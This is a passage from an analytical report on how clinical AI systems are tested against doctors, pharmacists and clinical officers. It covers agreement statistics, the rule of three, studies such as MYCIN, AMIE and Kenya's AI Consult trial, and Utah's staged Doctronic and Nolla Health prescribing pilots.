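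Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, object that an equivalence test can reject a model for being better than a typical annotator, because a better model increases agreement within the group. They test for non-inferiority instead, and by default allow disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. They found that about 100 items are often enough.

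### Rare errors

A hundred cases may be enough to compare a system's ordinary decisions with a pharmacist's, but not to find a fault that kills one patient in a thousand. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.*

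For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n.*

If a system makes no serious error in a test, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its true rate of serious errors is about three divided by the number of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 1.2 per cent after 250 cases without a serious error and 0.24 per cent after 1,250. A rate of 0.24 per cent would mean 240 serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A single serious error in 250 cases raises the limit from 1.2 to about 1.9 per cent.

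The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will face and that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors doubles, to 2.4 per cent when they find none in 250 cases.

Human professionals make serious errors too, so a regulator may prefer to compare the system's error rate with theirs. But if pharmacists and the system both make serious errors in 0.5 per cent of cases, a test needs nearly 10,000 cases from each to show that the system's rate is at most 0.25 percentage points higher. Few organisers could pay for that before approval, which is a practical reason to keep checking a system once it is in use.

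### Weighting errors by severity

Counting all disagreements equally treats a dangerous approval like an unnecessary refusal. The organisers could instead follow Volokh's suggestion and give worse mistakes more weight. Suppose approving a bad request counts as 50 points of harm and refusing a good one counts as 1, because a pharmacist will review the refused request the next day. The three systems in the kappa table each made ten mistakes, but the one that approves everything gets 500 points, the one that makes both kinds of mistake gets 255, and the one that refuses when in doubt gets 10.

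The weights are value judgments, and different drugs may need different weights. If a patient has run out of insulin, refusing a request for more may be as dangerous as a wrong approval. Pharmacists and patients should set the weights before anyone sees the results, because a vendor who chose them afterwards could favour whatever its system does well.

A weighted total can also let many small successes offset a disastrous error. A system might earn a better total than the pharmacists by avoiding hundreds of needless refusals, yet approve one fatal dose that the pharmacists would have caught. To prevent this, the organisers can set a separate limit on serious errors and use the rule of three to work out how many cases they need to check that a system meets it.

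## Blind comparisons of AI systems and doctors

Doctors have rated computer advice blind since the 1970s, and the programs have often done well. Early studies gave the program a finished case summary. In later studies, the program had to question an actor or a real patient. A few recent trials have followed patients to see whether they recovered.

### MYCIN's antibiotic advice

MYCIN was an expert system built at Stanford that recommended antibiotics. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before they know which germ is causing it. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty and three less senior people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the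 treatment each patient had actually received.

Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated each of the 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The experts saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that a program had written some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable germ, out of 10 |
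|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first by two ratings out of 80. The experts judged its advice unacceptable 35 per cent of the time, partly because they disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, a treatment that four of the experts had also chosen and the other four rejected. Neither MYCIN nor any of the Stanford specialists in the comparison would have met a regulatory standard of 80 per cent approval.

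Despite this result, MYCIN never went into routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether practising doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what legal issues it would raise. Blind ratings of ten old cases could not answer those questions. The ratings also did not account for the work of preparing each case. A doctor had already examined each patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings. In a hospital, somebody would have had to do all that and then type the findings into MYCIN. The study also did not evaluate MYCIN's ability to recommend further tests.

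### Written cases since MYCIN

Researchers still test systems on prepared cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, the first diagnosis from Doctorina, a specialised clinical system, matched the reference diagnosis in 82 per cent of 150 cases, against 57 per cent for the physicians. The gap roughly halved when the researchers also accepted any of the reference list's plausible alternatives, with Doctorina scoring 97 per cent and the physicians 85 per cent. Kimi, the best general-purpose model, scored 79 per cent on the stricter measure, only three points below Doctorina.

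Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported a larger lead. Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. But a generalist would normally refer many such cases to a specialist, so the result is good evidence that the system could help a generalist who has no specialist to ask, but weaker evidence that it could replace the specialist.

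*When ELIZA meets therapists*, a 2025 experiment by the psychologist S. Gabe Hatch and colleagues, compared ChatGPT with therapists in both an imitation test and a preference test. Thirteen therapists and ChatGPT each wrote responses to short descriptions of problems in couples therapy. The 830 participants could rarely tell which responses were ChatGPT's, and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher on principles of good therapy. In a *Correction* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues disclosed that Hatch owns a therapy practice, an interest unlikely to bias him towards ChatGPT.

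The paper's title refers to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was struck by how easily it kept up an "illusion of understanding". The participants in Hatch's experiment judged single responses, so they could not see whether understanding would last through an hour of conversation. ChatGPT also did not have to find out what was wrong, because it was given written descriptions. If one partner is afraid of the other, for instance, a therapist may learn this only by noticing a silence and asking to see that partner alone.

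### AMIE and the patient actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a test in which Google's AMIE had to gather the facts of each case itself. The test was a remote version of an examination that medical schools use, in which actors play patients from a script. The actors consulted AMIE and primary care physicians by text chat, in random order, across 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India.

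AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist doctors rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the measures, which came partly from a patient questionnaire and a scheme for assessing clinical skills. The measures overlap, because an actor who feels that a doctor listened will probably also find that doctor polite and trustworthy, so higher ratings on 25 measures are much weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be.

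The physicians had to consult by typing, which favored AMIE. They could not examine anyone or hear a tremor in a patient's voice, and most doctors don't diagnose by text chat. The patients were also scripted, so they had no medical history beyond the script, and nobody could follow up to see whether they got better.

Two further studies also used actors but tested a different task. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on treating illness over several visits. The 100 scenarios covered five specialties and drew on British clinical guidelines. AMIE's management of the cases was non-inferior to the physicians'. Treating illness over several visits is closer to a family doctor's work than making a single diagnosis, but the later visits were also scripted, so a bad treatment could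 not make a patient worse.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested AMIE under physician supervision. AMIE took the history and drafted a diagnosis and plan, but could not give the patient individual advice until a physician had reviewed the case. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did the same job under the same restriction. The supervising physicians strongly preferred AMIE's work. The restriction probably hampered the humans more, since they normally give advice during the consultation. This is the more relevant study for a clinic that plans to have a doctor approve every case, because it tests that arrangement, but it can't show what would happen if the doctor stopped checking.

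Doctors did better when they could see and speak to the patient. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports on 120 telehealth consultations, 30 in each of four groups. Primary care physicians equalled or outperformed a system called AI co-clinician in every area. They scored 84 per cent on diagnosis, against the system's 73, and 90 per cent on management plans, against 82. Their lead was largest in empathy, checking what the patient had understood, and asking about past illnesses. AMIE had beaten doctors on bedside manner in text consultations, so some of its lead may have come from the text format. However, AMIE and AI co-clinician are different systems, and 30 consultations per group is a small sample.

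AMIE now works by video. Google reports that in a randomised study with actors, clinical evaluators rated it favourably and the actors preferred video to text. Google still describes AMIE as a research system that needs more study before clinical use.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients in 2025. One hundred adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston first described their problem to AMIE by text. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses for them to raise with their clinician, who received the transcript and saw them within five days. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

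Eight weeks later, three doctors read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had put that diagnosis first in 56 per cent of cases, in its top three in 75 per cent and somewhere on its list in 90 per cent. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the diagnosis used to score AMIE was often a clinician's judgement.

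Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without being told the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. As with the contour studies, the lack of a significant difference does not establish equality, and Brodeur and colleagues set no margin for judging equivalence. The clinicians also had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's list, so the study can't show how well they would have done without AMIE.

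The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had an AI model put the plans into one format, but this blinding was only partly successful. Brodeur and colleagues report that the judges guessed the source correctly in 59 per cent of cases. The judges offered a guess in only 84 per cent of cases, so about 70 per cent of their guesses were right.

The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats, though by the rule of three the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. They stepped in to comment three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

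The patients were also easier to handle than those who might walk into a clinic, because staff had already screened out emergencies and the researchers had excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two of the 114 people who started the study still turned out, during the chat, to belong to an excluded group, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking. A system working alone would have to notice this and find a human to take over. No patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise one who did.

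Real patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Actors may be poor judges of trustworthiness because they have no real secrets to confide.

### Doctronic's 500 encounters

The company Doctronic cited a study of its own system when it applied to Utah for permission to run a prescribing pilot. The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), used 500 consecutive urgent-care encounters from one week in March 2025. Each patient first had a text chat with the AI system, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received the note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared the two notes without being told which was which. All the authors own shares in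 Doctronic.

The first diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases, and the treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2 per cent. Hayat and colleagues counted plans as aligned if they were compatible and would lead to similar results, which left room for considerable differences. In one of their examples, GPT-4 counted two plans for a woman with a sore throat and an upset stomach as aligned, although they differed on when to treat her for strep throat. The system rated a viral infection most likely and suggested antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician decided to treat her for strep straight away after learning that her daughter had just been diagnosed with it, a fact missing from the system's note.

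A clinician who read the system's note could easily have reconciled the two plans. Without a clinician, the woman would have gone for a test instead of getting treatment that day, and nobody would have known about her daughter. GPT-4 also scored the notes for overall similarity, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

A physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes in which the clinician's and the system's first diagnoses had not matched, and could tell which notes came from the AI. The physician preferred the system's note in some cases, including that of a woman who developed pain in her side soon after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The clinician had recommended ibuprofen and watching for further symptoms, while the system had suggested tests for kidney stones and a kidney infection.

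| Reviewer's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The AI's note was better | 35 |
| The clinician's note was better | 9 |
| The diagnoses were the same after all | 36 |
| Impossible to say | 17 |

These verdicts are encouraging for Doctronic, but they come from one unblinded reviewer. Nobody reviewed the matching pairs, where the system and the clinician could have made the same mistake. That was a real risk because the clinicians had the AI's note before they saw the patient and may have followed it. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy", but Doctronic's website presents the result under the heading "99% Accuracy".

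An AI system can give good advice and still often disagree with clinicians. Hayat and colleagues describe a study of another company's system at the Cedars-Sinai medical centre, in which the AI and the clinicians agreed in 57 per cent of 461 visits. Experts rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 per cent of cases and the clinicians' in 67 per cent.

Doctronic's study left out emergencies and did not follow the patients afterwards. It also did not test prescription renewal, where the diagnosis is usually settled and the danger may be a new drug interaction or a change in kidney function. Hayat and colleagues call the system autonomous because it ran the chat and wrote its note without help, but a clinician saw every patient.

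### Trials that followed the patients

The largest of these outcome studies took place in Kenya, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that reads the officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when officers had the tool.

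*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool in the same network. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
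| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The difference was not statistically significant.

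The experts' ratings were more favourable and, taken alone, would have suggested that the tool was a clear success. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the experts would call the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74 per cent higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71 per cent higher.

Several explanations could reconcile the two results. About 98 per cent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of catching high blood pressure. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Finally, the experts judged the notes, which the tool may have improved more than the care. For example, an officer who adds a missing symptom after a warning produces a better record, even if the patient's treatment stays the same.

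In a Nigerian study by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. Because the physicians had seen the patients, they could notice symptoms that neither plan mentioned, which a judge who reads only the notes can't do.

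According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Kenyan trial was one of the first to test whether generative AI improves results for patients. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of equal safety. They set no non-inferiority margin for harm, and detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

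### Evidence about working without a clinician

As of late 2026, the evidence on outcomes is about AI that assists a clinician. In all the studies with patients, the system's advice went through a human before it could affect treatment.

| Study | Who gathered the facts | Who decided on the patient's treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Hospital doctors | The hospital doctors, before the test | None after the test |
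| Couples therapy | The researchers, in writing | Nobody, as there were no clients | None |
| AMIE with actors | AMIE, by text | Nobody, as the patients were actors | None |
| AMIE in Boston | AMIE, then a clinician | The clinician | Records after 8 weeks |
| Doctronic | The system, then a clinician | The clinician | None |
| AI Consult in Kenya | A clinical officer | The clinical officer | 14 days |

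The first three rows are evidence about the quality of advice. They can justify letting a doctor use the system for a second opinion, since the doctor can reject what looks wrong. The Boston and Doctronic studies show that a system can also take a history from a real patient, which it would have to do if it worked alone. Neither study shows that patients would have been safe following the system's advice without a clinician.

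Some of the most useful evidence about unsupervised use comes from secondary results. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice attached to the tool's most serious warnings. They judged 92 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases, and the experts judged their decision whether to follow it unjustified in 72 per cent.

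The figures support getting officers to take warnings seriously more strongly than they support removing the officers. Without them, nobody could have rejected the tool's 42 pieces of bad advice, and the tool also relied on them to examine patients and record their findings. A supporter of autonomy could still fairly conclude that the officers were often the weaker part of the arrangement.

The largest gap in these comparisons is escalation. Before the AI was involved, the Boston clinic and the Kenyan researchers removed patients who needed emergency care, and Doctronic's cases were routine. The exclusions were a sensible precaution, but they removed the cases that would best test whether the system stops when it should.

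A larger trial may narrow the gap. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced that Google would test conversational AI across the United States with Included Health, a virtual care company. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing.

Researchers can also learn more about unsupervised use without removing the clinician. They can record the system's decision, hide it until the clinician has decided, and follow up the patients to see which decision was right. Hayat and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's note and following up the patients in future studies of Doctronic. If researchers also include the patients whom earlier studies screened out, they can count how often the system would have sent home a patient who needed emergency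 care.

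## Removing supervision in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026, an AI system built by Doctronic began handling prescription renewals for patients in Utah. The state is using an agreement test to decide when the system may prescribe alone. At first, physicians check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If their checks satisfy the state, the system will issue renewals itself, and physicians will eventually review only a sample.

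In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules while a company tests an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to penalise the system for practising without a licence. It makes the same promise to clinicians whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, so in the final phase a renewal may carry the name of someone who never looked at it. Patients can still sue for harm, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

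The senator who sponsored the underlying law said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the pilot followed the principle of "doctor, not device". That describes the first phase well, but in the last phase the device would decide most renewals.

### What the system may renew

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, a national network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and checks for side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and after a limited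 number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations that the system may renew, including atorvastatin for cholesterol, sertraline for depression, contraceptives and vitamins. The system may not renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the system may renew metformin and statins even though the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

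The system must escalate a case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case falls outside clinical guidelines, the drug may be causing complications, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI.

These rules have one gap. If the system can't confirm who the patient is or read her label, it gives her an email address for technical support. But a patient whose photograph is blurred may need a physician as much as one with a side effect if she has only two days of blood pressure tablets left.

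### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with physicians; share of renewals that reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

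In the first two phases, the reviewers also assess how well the system took the patient's history and checked for drug interactions. Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals. It must also report any harm it learns of, but none of the benchmarks for the first two phases measures whether patients stayed well.

The agreement names the rates that Doctronic has to measure but sets no figure that any of them must reach. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two starts, again without a figure. State officials will therefore decide what counts as enough after they have seen the results. The state could have set a minimum and kept the right to hold back a system that met it but still worried officials, although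 they might reasonably reply that nobody knew in 2025 what a good score would be.

Published accounts also differ on how many cases physicians review first. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the threshold at the first 250 renewals "of each drug class". The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, with no count by class. The agreement also overrides any other understanding between the parties unless they amend it in writing, so 250 patients is the figure to use.

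The drug list has nine classes, so a count by class would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals. With 250 patients in total and 192 entries on the list, physicians may see many of the drugs once or not at all. If patients were spread evenly over the list, only about seven would be taking one of its five drugs against blood clots. These drugs can cause serious bleeding, and even a perfect record in seven cases is almost no evidence of safety.

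### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the early results, which came out in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It did not recommend renewal in the other 28 per cent. The physicians thought 69 per cent of its escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. If that rate holds for all the cases it declined to renew, 100 requests would divide roughly as follows:

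| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| System did not recommend renewal | 19 | 9 |

Overall agreement is then about 85 per cent, with a kappa of about 0.6. The patients in the nine bottom-row cases lost some time. The six cases above them are the worrying ones, because a system working alone would have issued those renewals.

In these disputed cases, the first physician wanted more information before renewing. A second physician reviewed the case and usually thought this unnecessary. In 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

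The 97 per cent figure overstates the system's performance. Doctronic seems to have asked for second opinions only on disputed renewals, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician who approved two-thirds of those renewals at random would also have raised the rate from 91 to 97 per cent.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, makes a better argument, which is that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, the system is doing about as well as an agreement test can show. But the slides don't give either rate. Measuring how often physicians agree with each other requires two of them to review the same randomly chosen requests independently. Second opinions on disputed cases can't supply this rate, because physicians are most likely to differ on those cases.

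Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't say how many patients it included. The pilot was still in phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, so the results may well come from fewer than that. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the company's product and apparently knew what it had recommended. The state has started an independent review.

In phase two, however, patients might already have their pills by the time a reviewer questioned the renewal. At the same rates, if 1,000 patients each made one request, the system would issue about 720 renewals. A first reviewer would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither reviewer.

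Most of those renewals might still do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was benefiting patients.

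Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how often physicians found it too cautious. This would spare some patients a wait, but the system may also approve some requests that it now correctly escalates. The physicians' earlier reviews would also be weaker evidence about the new version. Under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep improving the system, but improvements do not restart the count of 250.

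The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, and it isn't clear whether it had moved past that phase by December 2026. The original agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, so the pilot could continue beyond October 2026 only if the state granted the one extension available, of up to a year.

### What the reviewers could not see

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidney function had worsened and the system hadn't found out, the physician might not know either, and both would wrongly approve the renewal. Unlike the clinicians in Doctronic's study of 500 encounters, a physician who reads only the file can't ask the patient about what the system missed.

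A fuller medical record would help, because Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets in March but not that a hospital doctor told her in April to stop taking them. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered barring renewals unless Doctronic could obtain the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It chose a milder rule, under which Doctronic must recommend these steps but may still renew if the patient declines, as long as it records why.

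The Office mainly argued that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days based on their own records. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. The Office also feared that a strict rule would exclude the people the pilot might help most, since an estimated 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

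This again raises the question of which humans to compare the system with, and the Office acknowledged a weakness in its own comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Doctronic's system can do neither, and it handles long-term illness, where past test results matter most. Queue-based renewals are a closer comparison, but the Office conceded that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review them.

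Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had also objected to particular drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed tighter rules for them:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding and other risks before every refill and escalate if any answer is yes; physician visit at about day 90, then review twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
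| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

These rules narrow the system's domain of operation drug by drug, which seems more useful than a single agreement rate for the whole list. A high score on allergy tablets shouldn't qualify the system to renew a blood thinner. The state's slides list the removal of one drug and "clarification of process on certain drugs" among the changes to the pilot.

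The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and its liability for each claim was capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot, because Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors can be sued.

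### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter on 20 April 2026. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They complained that they had heard of the pilot only once it was running. They also argued that no refill is routine, because a physician must check each time whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it now interacts badly with another. Without that check, they warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

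The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press how he saw the state's attitude: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." He was speaking only for himself. ABC News published the AP report as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They pointed out that the system must ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, which the board wanted a physician to consider. They considered the pilot safe as it stood because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. They also rebuked the board members for acting outside a public meeting, but invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates with them.

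The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but it is weaker against the board's larger objection, because phase two removes the prior review that makes phase one safe. The two sides also compare the system with different kinds of physician. The board describes a careful physician who reconsiders the treatment at each refill, while the state's May memorandum describes a busy one clearing a queue. Doctronic's system could easily be worse than the first and better than the second. Rather than argue further, the state would learn more from a trial that compared the system with ordinary renewals and followed the patients.

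Relations have since improved. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. The state has also formed an advisory group that includes physicians and pharmacists and has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

### The medical associations

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board's chair about the pilot, expressing concern about any proposal to let AI approve renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability". Like the board, it sees a refill request as a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Phase one meets the requirement for contemporaneous review. Phase two probably doesn't, whatever the agreement rate, because a physician would still read every case but only after the system had issued the renewal.

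The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians. When the pilot became public, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians.

Just as Doctronic has an interest in opening up prescribing, doctors have an interest in keeping it to themselves, so their claims should be checked. Reviewers could easily check the claim that refills sometimes reveal a new problem by counting how many phase-one patients turned out to need a change of treatment, and how many of those the system had escalated.

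Some physicians outside the associations would accept AI prescribing under tougher conditions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts don't oppose this in principle, but want the system to meet standards as rigorous as doctors' years of testing and training. In a similar model, one of several long-term possibilities in the state's slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would then monitor the system through a "digital residency".

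### Nolla Health's acne pilot

In October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot with a stricter test. Its app prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah, including people who have never had a prescription for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app offers only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't cover severe acne. The patient answers questions and scans her face from five angles, and the system picks from treatment plans approved in advance.

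ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages as the company described them:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review by sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
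| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | 95% |
| Serious adverse events allowed | No figure | None |
| Minimum length of early stages | None | 4 weeks, then 8 weeks |

Nolla needs the state's written approval as well as a good score before each new stage. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages a little differently, with one physician at first and daily review in the second stage, but in both accounts a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app therefore started out supervised, although the headline of Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, could suggest otherwise.

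Doctronic's results show how much passing a test depends on the way agreement is counted. Doctronic would fail Nolla's test with its 91 per cent agreement with first reviewers, but pass with the 97 per cent figure that includes second opinions. Two physicians will review each of Nolla's early cases. A strict rule would count a case as agreement only if both accepted the prescription, but the company's summary doesn't specify which rule applies.

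A hundred cases is also a small sample for a 95 per cent threshold. A system that physicians would agree with only 93 per cent of the time in the long run would still score at least 95 out of 100 about three times in ten. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Serious harm from acne cream is rare, so meeting this requirement may mostly reflect luck and the mildness of the drugs. Missed diagnoses seem the greater danger, for example if the scan shows a skin condition that only looks like acne. Four weeks is also too short to tell whether most acne treatments have worked.

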